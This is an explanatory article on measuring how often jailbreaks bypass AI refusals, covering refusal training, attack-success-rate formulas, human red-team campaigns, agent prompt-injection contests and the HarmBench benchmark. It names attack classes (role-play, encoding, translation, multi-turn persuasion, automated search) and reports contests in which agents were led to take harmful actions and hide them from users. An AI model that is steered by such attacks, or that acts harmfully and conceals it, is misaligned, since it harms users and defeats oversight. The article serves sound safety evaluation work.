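# Measuring how often adversarial prompts bypass an AI model's refusals

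## What a refusal bypass rate measures

Companies train the large language models behind AI chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A jailbreak is a prompt or prompting method that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The bypass rate, which most papers call the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained the refused help.

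The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record kept by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. In November 2026 it listed single-attempt bypass rates of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. Each rate depends on the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the grading, as well as on the model.

### How a model comes to refuse

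A language model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse in later stages, called post-training. One method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of such training examples, divides the answers into a short stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request (that it is illegal, say, or physically dangerous). In another method, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to favor the kind they chose. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes these preference methods as a common way to teach refusal.

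Developers use written policies to decide which requests belong in that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes post-training toward the values in a written constitution. It also describes a Usage Policy that lists prohibited uses. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has the model obey its users, and the developers who build on it, except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion". In a safe completion, the model answers what it safely can and leaves out the dangerous part. This counts as a refusal too, because the model has declined to give the help requested, even if it never says no.

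Developers then add filters around the model called safety classifiers, which flag or block harmful exchanges. A classifier can be a separate model or a check on the main model's internal signals. Some classifiers screen the request before the model answers, while others read the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes blocking safeguards like these, training, and monitoring as layers of one defence. A "safeguard" is any such layer, including refusal training.

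### Why refusal is only a tendency

Even after all this training, whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on how the request is phrased. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms that kept its meaning, then gave every version to 16 open models ten times. They counted a request as a failure if any of the ten tries produced harmful help. Between the original form and the worst of the others, the failure rate rose by 15 percentage points in the least affected model and by 71 in the most affected.

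A simple test on the models' internal signals could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an accuracy of around 70% in every grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues traced the problem to post-training data that rely heavily on one form, and more varied data reduced the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%. Sensitivity to wording can also make models refuse benign requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) documents cases in which a single word has this effect on small open models.

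Chance also affects whether a model refuses. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across the 20 runs. In one model examined more closely, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm got nearly the same verdict every time. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely continuation, 5% to 12% of requests received different verdicts. Larsen attributes this remaining variation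 to rounding in the hardware and noise in the grading.

Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused when choosing the most likely text at every step, then drew ten random responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting. For 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

The models in these experiments are small compared with the leading commercial models, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But it makes sense to think of any model as having some probability of refusing each wording of a request. An attack is an attempt to lower that probability.

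### Finding a failure and counting failures

Red-teaming is the deliberate testing of a system by people or programs that act as attackers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of red-teaming that are easily confused. Often the aim is an "existence proof", which takes only one success to show that a failure is possible. The tester tries whatever comes to mind, changes approach at will and stops after succeeding. The result is useful to the developer, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

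Estimating how often prompts bypass a model's refusals requires a fixed plan. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such an estimate to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one, that result by itself describes only the patients in the trial. To conclude that the drug is better for the wider population who might take it, the trial's patients must resemble that population, and the trial must have measured the same outcome in both groups. Likewise, a bypass rate of 65% on a list of requests by itself describes only that list. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of bypass rates don't justify broader conclusions.

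A team measuring a bypass rate needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. A teenager with a free account and a funded group with its own copy of the model will bypass refusals at different rates, and both rates can be correct.

### One measurement, step by step

To measure how well one attack works on one model, a team first chooses harmful requests, say 20, all for help that the developer's policy forbids. This step is easy to get wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study and found that one was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests in the political activities category to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

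Next, the team gives the model all 20 requests with no attack. The share it complies with is the baseline rate. If it complies with one, the baseline is 5%. A high baseline can mean that the model is unsafe or that the list was badly chosen. The earlier study reported baselines between 31% and 52% on those 160 requests, depending on the model, and the dating-app question suggests part of the reason.

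Then comes the attack. Most attacks belong to one of a few broad classes, and many combine several:

- Role-play attacks place the request inside a fiction or give the model a character to play.
- Encoding attacks disguise the text of the request in a form that the model can still interpret.
- Translation attacks put the request into another language, often one with little presence in the model's safety training.
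- Multi-turn persuasion spreads the request over a conversation that moves toward the harmful goal by degrees.
- Automated search leaves the work to a program, which produces many candidate prompts and keeps those that come closest to succeeding.

The team first chooses how many responses to collect per request, a number usually written K. It then applies its attack to each of the 20 requests. Here K is 3, so there are 60 responses. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model (papers often say "judge"), marks each response as a bypass or not. Graders make mistakes, sometimes enough to change the ranking of attacks.

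Last, the team adds up the results by request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

where *n* is the number of requests, and *b*ᵢ is 1 if the grader marked at least one of the (up to K) responses to request *i* as a bypass, and 0 if it marked none. The team may stop early on a request once a response succeeds, since further responses cannot change that request's score.

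Suppose a model responds three times to each of 20 requests, giving 60 responses. Three requests yield the harmful help all three times, three yield it only in the first response, three only in the second, and the remaining eleven never do.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate: first response only | 6 of 20 requests | 30% |
| Best-of-3 rate: any of three responses | 9 of 20 requests | 45% |
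| Share of all responses | 15 of 60 responses | 25% |

A one-shot rate allows one response per request. A best-of-K rate counts a request as bypassed if any of K responses succeeds, so it never falls as K grows. The 25% in the bottom row is useful to know, but it isn't what papers usually mean by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say the name is misleading because it sounds like a share of attacks, while the usual calculation gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met.

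Twenty requests are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they are a random sample of the requests the team cares about, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 45% runs from roughly 26% to 66%. With 100 requests and the same result, it would run from about 36% to 55%. Neither interval corrects for an unrepresentative list of requests.

The baseline shows how much the attack itself contributed. In the example, the one-shot rate rose from 5% to 30%, a gain of 25 points. (Comparing the best-of-3 rate with a one-shot baseline would overstate the attack's effect.) Without a baseline, a reader can easily misjudge which model an attack affects more. Nguyen and colleagues ran one automated search attack on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023, with 50 requests each. A language model graded how specific and convincing each harmful answer was. The attack's rate was 34% on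 Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2, but Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests when asked plainly, and Llama 2 with none. The attack therefore gained more on Llama 2 (18 points) than on Vicuna (10 points).

Recent models tend to have low baselines, but a low baseline is little indication of how a model fares under attack. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and measured a baseline of 0.3% on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they used an attack on the model that they had fixed in advance and never varied, the rate reached as much as 99.4%.

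### The model that refuses everything

A program that replies to every message with the same apology is useless, but its bypass rate is 0% for any list of requests and any K, because no attack can get harmful help from it.

So a bypass rate should be reported with a figure for false refusals, meaning refusals or blocks of legitimate requests. To measure these, the team compiles a second list, of harmless requests, and counts how many the model refuses. The list is most informative when its requests are close to the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary, because a model trained to be cautious is likely to refuse those by mistake. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type, and gives refusals more weight.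 The apologising program would get full marks for refusing harmful requests and none for complying with harmless ones. A lax model and an overcautious one can get the same combined score, so someone choosing between them would want to see both rates.

### The bare model and the product

A language model's bypass rates depend on how it is set up, and people rarely use a model on its own. A chatbot on a website adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, and often safety classifiers too. Software developers can reach the model more directly through an API, an interface for other programs, and may send no system prompt at all.

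In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt, using plain harmful requests in seven languages and no attack. Through the API, without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses gave no help with the harm. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The baseline rate therefore fell from about 5.3% to about 0.5% with no change to the model itself. False refusals rose only slightly, from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic says that it grades strictly, and that many of the failing API responses discouraged the harmful act but still gave procedural detail. Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time classifiers and monitoring it uses in production, so neither figure describes the full product.

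Those classifiers can make a test's results misleading if the team overlooks them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers on the earlier Claude Fable 5 screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and a flagged prompt never reached the model. API users got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and at least one app noted the switch only in a separate log. A tester using the API could therefore attribute the classifiers' refusals to Fable 5, and a tester using an app could grade Opus 4.8's answers by mistake.

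The threat model determines whether to test a model with or without added safeguards. Artificial Analysis aims to simulate a motivated attacker, so it tests proprietary models through their developers' services, with whatever protection those include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because an attacker who downloads the weights can leave the classifiers out.

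## Human red-team campaigns: Anthropic's 2022 study and later open contests

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to try to make its chatbots say harmful things. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the results in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 of the attacks. The models are long obsolete, but the paper describes in detail who the testers were, what they were told to do and how they were paid, and anyone who organizes a human campaign today has to decide the same things.

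### How the sessions ran

Anthropic recruited 307 of the testers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. It told them to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but let them choose what to aim for and decide what counted as harmful.

Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short description of the planned attack. After every message, the tester saw two responses from the model and picked the more harmful one. This gave each message two chances to produce a harmful response, so the campaign's success rates aren't comparable with one-shot rates. Anthropic also used the choices to train a separate model that scores how harmless a response is. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the tester rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

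Anthropic used four versions of a model at each of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It assigned testers to these twelve models at random, and the testers didn't know which one they were talking to.

| Treatment | How it worked | Attacks collected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model saw one example conversation, so that it would act as a chatbot | 5,152 |
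| Prompted | The model saw 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 responses, and the tester saw the two that the scoring model rated least harmful | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning | Anthropic trained the prompted model to write responses that the scoring model rated highly | 7,871 |

The prompted models have the most attacks because Anthropic needed conversations with the largest of them to train the scoring model.

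### Which models were harder to attack

Testers reported success in about 35% of attacks across all the models. Ganguli and colleagues compared the models on these self-ratings and on the scoring model's rating of the worst response in each conversation.

On both measures, the prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same example conversations had made models less toxic in an earlier test with a fixed set of prompts. They suggest that those prompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues say they tended to be harmless by being evasive. A program that refused everything would also be hard to attack, and some of these models' advantage may be of that kind.

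The paper's headline finding is that, by the scoring model's ratings, models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other three kinds showed no trend. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained the reinforcement learning models to get high marks from that same scoring model, so their high marks are weak evidence that people found the bigger ones harder to attack.

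### How far reviewers agreed

Testers may overrate their own attacks. To check, Anthropic drew 500 conversations with the largest prompted model and 500 with the largest reinforcement learning model, and had three other people rate each one. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

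With the original tester included, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. They call this "poor to fair" agreement. Different graders could therefore have produced a figure noticeably different from 35% for the same conversations.

People sometimes disagree about results because they can't always tell whether a response is dangerous. Some testers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues doubted that those testers could judge the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) report that their lead author labelled 1,040 responses using a written rule, but that the rule didn't remove the need for background knowledge. An annotator who can program can judge whether a piece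 of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human annotation, and most relied on classifiers or language models.

### Why the rate depends on who took part

About 50 of the testers produced roughly 80% of the attacks in the 2022 campaign, and some testers were much more skilled than others. Suppose that skilled testers succeed in 60% of their conversations with a model and novices in 10%. A campaign against that same model would have a success rate of 50% if skilled testers held 80% of the conversations, but 20% if they held 20%.

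Ganguli and colleagues ran a statistical analysis that accounted for differences between testers, and their main comparisons between models still held. Random assignment also gave each model a mix of strong and weak attackers. These comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the 35% figure.

The testers also chose their own goals. In the sample that reviewers labelled by topic, the most common were discrimination and hate speech, and attacks seeking advice on lying or cheating succeeded relatively often. A crowd that preferred other topics would have produced a different success rate. An open-ended campaign also can't show that a model resists an attack nobody tried. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get malicious code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff found that role-play attacks worked on the reinforcement learning models, but the released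 data contains no attacks of this kind.

The testers' backgrounds matter for the same reason. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and only one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, warns that skewed groups like this can miss risks to other communities, citing evidence that race, gender and region influence what people judge harmful.

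Language can matter even more. Singapore's media and technology regulator describes one example from the country's 2026 red-teaming challenge (IMDA, 2026). An attack in English took just over an hour and 58 techniques, while in Khmer the first simple question worked. This is a single case, but a team that tested only in English would have judged the model much harder to break.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for recruiting the public, citing exercises that include a US pilot open to all residents and an earlier Singapore challenge across nine countries. A broad crowd is more likely to notice problems that specialists miss. But if the threat model is a skilled attacker, adding novices mostly adds failed attempts.

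### Choosing, instructing and paying testers

Organizers who worry about skilled attackers can recruit them directly. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before, to a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding flaws in its filters, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). People who are good at jailbreaking may not know enough chemistry or medicine to judge the answers, so a campaign may need one group to attack and another to grade. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the same untrained workers did both jobs in the 2022 campaign.

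Organizers must also decide whether to assign goals. Assigning goals lets them count how many the attackers reached and ensures that someone tries the important ones, but attackers may overlook harms that the organizers didn't think of. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions loose to encourage creativity, and they say they don't know what the right balance is.

Small changes to the instructions given to attackers can affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote them to name different harms more or less precisely. They gave the 45 versions to a language model acting as the attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly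 as much as changing the target model (1.31). For GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and about 5% when they named something more specific. Human attackers may respond differently, but they also read instructions, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the attackers were given.

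How workers are paid also affects the attacks they write. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Some realized they could earn faster by reusing a template and changing a word or two each time, and Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low in quality. Anthropic paid the Upwork freelancers by the hour, which removes the reason to rush but doesn't reward better attacks. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 per attack.

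### Protecting the testers

Red-teamers have to imagine and write disturbing material as well as read it. Anthropic warned its testers about what they might see, required no particular topic, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. It also paid the reviewers by the hour and gave them a group chat with the research staff, because content moderation specialists had advised that quotas and isolation make such work more stressful.

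In a survey of the reviewers, the average rating for feeling "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is low, but it comes from 49 responses by 15 people, and because the survey was optional, reviewers who disliked the work may not have answered. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that psychological research on red-teamers is still limited. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends peer support and protections that vary with the work, since methods that help one kind of tester may not help another.

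These protections can also affect who takes part. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) drew on design sessions with 15 designers of crowdsourced tasks, 11 workers and three platform representatives. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings, while task designers feared that detailed warnings would put people off. If they do, the remaining testers are those most willing to handle the material, and the success rate measures what that group can do. Organizers should still tell everyone about the risks, and they should report how many people declined.

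### An open contest in numbers

Large human campaigns are now often contests with assigned goals and prizes. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran one against AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a patient database or an online shop. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models with 44 goals, such as getting a medical agent to reveal another patient's records. Automated graders judged the attempts, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

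Contestants attacked the agents directly, by writing to them as a user, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as a web page or a log file. The indirect method, usually called indirect prompt injection, isn't quite a jailbreak, since the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. The contest's overall figures therefore mix refusal bypasses with a related kind of failure.

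Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or about 3.5%. Success rates differed widely between the most and least resistant models, but contestants achieved every goal on both.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 110,089 | 76,228 |
| Successful attacks | 1,613 | 4,951 |
| Successes as a share of chats | 1.47% | 6.49% |
| Goals reached at least once | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 |

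The 1.47% is the share of attempts that succeeded, so it doesn't measure how many goals attackers reached. A single attacker who needed 3,000 attempts to reach all 44 goals would also have a success rate of 1.47%. The rate does indicate how much effort each success took, which averaged about 68 attempts against Claude and about 15 against Llama.

The success rate depends on the denominator too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7% for the same contest because it divides by user sessions, which can presumably contain several chats each. It reports 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, so the overall rate also depends on how often contestants chose each kind.

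*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most cases, also hid this from its user. Contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for grading. They held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions, because contestants had already discarded most of their failures.

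Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of chats with it and reached 13 of the 37 goals (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of chats and reached all 37. In 2025, contestants reached every goal on every model, but the lower share for Opus 4.5 isn't clear evidence that the best models have improved. The goals and rules had changed, and contestants had only about 12,000 chats with Opus 4.5, compared with 110,000 with the most resistant model in 2025. More attempts might have raised the share of goals reached, since successes against every model in the 2026 contest were still accumulating at a roughly steady pace.

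Neither contest supports a general rule that larger or more capable models are harder to attack. In the 2026 contest, the larger Claude models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, but across all 13 models the link between capability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant.

### What prizes do to the attacks

The 2025 contest paid out $171,800 in prizes for the most "unique breaks", for speed, for being the first to break a particular model on a particular goal, and for newcomers who managed a single success. The top five contestants tied at 924 unique breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every combination of model and goal that counted.

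Under rules like these, a contestant who has succeeded once has little reason to test how reliably the attack works. Dziemian and colleagues later reran successful attacks from the 2026 contest on the same models, and many failed the second time. Contestants have a strong reason to try a working attack on other models and goals. In the largest family of near-identical attacks in 2026, one person produced 63 successful versions across 21 scenarios and nine models. Templates were also common in 2022, but Anthropic paid by the task then, so using a template could be worthwhile even if the attack failed.

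Prizes also concentrate the effort among fewer people. In 2026, the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. To spread attention across the models, the organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each contestant, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. As in 2022, the ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the rates. Dziemian and colleagues warn against using the rates to measure security in real use. Contestants could see the whole conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, and the organizers asked some companies to switch off their filters.

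Contests are useful because people adapt their attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the 2026 data, argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target. Contests also produce attacks that researchers can replay on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more resistant, but the comparison favors it because 344 of those attacks came from people who had been targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from people targeting Gemini 3 Pro.

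## HarmBench: a fixed set of harmful requests and automated attacks

Human campaigns are hard to repeat because the next group of testers will have different skills and choose different goals. To compare dozens of models, or a new attack with an old one, researchers need to use the same requests and grading every time. HarmBench, a widely used test of this kind, consists of 510 harmful requests and a standard procedure for attacking models and grading their answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used the test to compare 18 attacks across 33 models.

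### Incompatible tests before 2024

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. One paper used 40 harmful requests and graded the answers by hand, another used 50 and graded the answers with GPT-4, and a third used 390 and a different language model as grader. The papers also rarely compared the same attacks, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest.

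The length of the answers also differed. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit the number of tokens per answer to save computing time. Some early papers searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a bypass. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this kind of grading, the choice of limit could change an attack's measured bypass rate by up to 30%. Rates fell as answers got longer, probably in part because a short limit can cut an answer off before the model refuses.

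### AdvBench and its duplicates

Several of these papers took their requests from AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created to test an automated search attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful sentences that an attacker tries to make the model repeat exactly. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 example instructions themselves, then repeatedly showed an uncensored language model five of them and had it write ten new ones.

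This produced a long list quickly, but the model repeated itself. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) used a program to score how similar AdvBench's instructions were to each other. They found that over 45% were nearly identical to at least one other, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct requests in the list.

Duplicates can distort a bypass rate. If a fifth of a list makes the same request in slightly different words, a model's response to that request can move the rate by up to 20 percentage points. Duplicates also make it harder to tell whether an attack works on new requests. Zou and colleagues developed a single attack on 25 of the instructions and then tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 84% of those against the smallest Llama 2 model, but that result would be more convincing if the list were less repetitive.

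### How HarmBench works

HarmBench calls its harmful requests "behaviors" and divides them into four types.

| Type | Requests | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained request |
| Contextual | 100 | A request and a background text that it refers to |
| Copyright | 100 | A request for the text of a copyrighted book or song |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request and an image |

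It also sorts them by subject: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm.

To choose the requests, the researchers had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies. They then wrote requests by hand for things that most people wouldn't want a public chatbot to do. They removed or changed any request that many people might make for innocent reasons. For example, someone who asks for encryption code could be writing ransomware, but ordinary programmers need it too, so the model's developer is unlikely to want it to refuse.

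The researchers also wanted to include many requests that a model could help with more than a search engine could. To check this, one of them took 20 random requests from each of three lists and spent ten minutes searching Google for answers. The answers were easy to find for half of the AdvBench sample, but for none of the sample from HarmBench's contextual requests. The samples were small and only one person searched, but the difference is large.

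Of the 510 requests, 100 are for development and 410 are for testing. A team can tune its attack or defence on the development requests as much as it likes, but it must not tune on the test requests or on others that mean the same thing. Otherwise the team could fit its method to those particular requests, and the result would overstate how well the method works on new ones.

Mazeika and colleagues provide two graders for a similar reason. Some attacks use a grader during their search to check whether a prompt has worked. If the same grader then produces the final score, the attack may score well by exploiting that grader's mistakes.

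The main grader is a version of Llama 2 that the researchers trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts, and it agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. They didn't use GPT-4 itself because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, which would make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones. The grader counts a clear attempt to help as a bypass even if the answer is wrong, because HarmBench is meant to measure a model's willingness to help separately from its skill. For copyright requests, a program instead checks whether the answer reproduces the protected text.

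HarmBench limits each answer to 512 tokens. The model always picks the most likely next token, so each attack prompt gets a single answer. Some attacks generate several prompts per request, and HarmBench then reports the share of prompts that worked. If one prompt in five succeeds on a request, the attack scores 20% on it, whereas a best-of-5 rate would count the request as fully bypassed.

### The 2024 results

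The models in the first HarmBench comparison are now obsolete, but the results changed what researchers believed about jailbreaks. The table gives bypass rates for five of the models on the 320 test requests that don't involve images.

| Model | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | Prompts from a search on four open models | Prompts revised by an attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.6% | 0.7% | 19.3% | 9.4% |
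| Llama 2 70B Chat | 3.1% | 2.4% | 21.8% | 14.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 20.0% | 40.5% | 55.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.7% | 2.6% | 22.3% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

No attack worked well on every model. One automated search that starts from human-written jailbreaks had a success rate of 75.6% on Zephyr 7B but 0% on Llama 2 7B. Zephyr is an open model whose developers hadn't trained it to avoid harmful answers.

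Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that no model resisted every attack. Llama 2 7B looks very safe in the first two columns of the table, but a search that used the model's own weights succeeded 31.9% of the time. The conclusion is less clear for Claude 2, since no attack on it succeeded more than about 4% of the time. But the researchers couldn't turn off the filters in Anthropic's service or run the searches that need a model's weights, so the low rates are weak evidence of how well Claude 2 itself had learned to refuse.

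Within a family of models, size did not predict resistance. The search that used the model's weights succeeded 31.9%, 30.3% and 39.1% of the time on the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. This was surprising because Anthropic's 2022 campaign had suggested that models trained with reinforcement learning get harder to attack as they grow. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training matters more than size. Copyright requests were again an exception. Attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, perhaps because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text even when they complied.

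To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models that some attacks rely on with an open one, Mixtral 8x7B. They acknowledge that this may have weakened those attacks, so the results may understate how effective the attacks can be.

Compliance also varied widely by type of request. When asked plainly, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 10% of the standard requests and 52% of the contextual ones, so the same model can have a low or high baseline depending on which part of the list is used.

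### What makes a request a fair test

A bypass rate is only meaningful if the model should have refused the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this problem in the list of 160 supposedly harmful requests mentioned earlier, from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in the list's political activities category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibited political campaigning.

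Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be harmless.

Many of the problems come from how the requests are phrased. Several ask whether the model *can* do something, so it could answer yes without doing anything the policy forbids. Others leave out necessary details. One of the two harmless requests asks for help producing social media posts for a political campaign but doesn't say what the campaign is about. Llama 3 responded by asking for more information, which a grader that only looks for refusals would count as a bypass.

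Requests like these raise the baseline rate. Suppose that a model complies with a share *p* of the truly harmful requests on a list and a share *q* of the harmless ones, and that harmless requests make up a share *h* of the list. Then

$$\text{baseline rate} = (1-h)\,p + h\,q$$

If *p* is 5%, *q* is 90% and a quarter of the list is harmless, the measured baseline is about 26%, although the model complies with only 5% of the harmful requests. The attack will also look weaker than it is. If it raises *p* from 5% to 25% and leaves *q* unchanged, the measured rate rises from 26% to 41%, a gain of 15 points instead of 20. Wrongly refusing the harmless requests would also improve a model's score.

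In Chu and colleagues' results, baselines reached 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. Even if every request on a list were harmful, comparing rates between categories would be risky, because one category may contain easier requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The same caution applies to *ECHO* (2026), a paper on an automated attack. It reports that HarmBench's cybercrime and chemical and biological categories had the highest bypass rates on all five models tested. The paper attributes this to the attack's scoring, which favors the detailed instructions these requests call for.

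A request can also be too vague to grade. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) uses only requests that call for specific harmful information, so that a general answer is less likely to pass as a bypass. *JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic to detect false refusals, and experts have reviewed the more recent DeepHarm requests.

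Golchin and Wetter also object that HarmBench's requests don't sound like those of real attackers. Many state their harmful purpose openly, in words that a model can easily learn to associate with refusal. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 to reword HarmBench's 200 standard requests, removing this language but keeping the purpose, and the average bypass rate across ten models rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. A low bypass rate on the original requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same requests in less obvious words. The exact size of the increase is less certain because GPT-5.1 also did the grading.

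### How a public test ages

Even a well-designed test becomes less informative once its requests are public, because developers can train on them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that runs the same test in the same way on two versions of its system, without knowing that the newer version was trained on it. The two scores are therefore not comparable.

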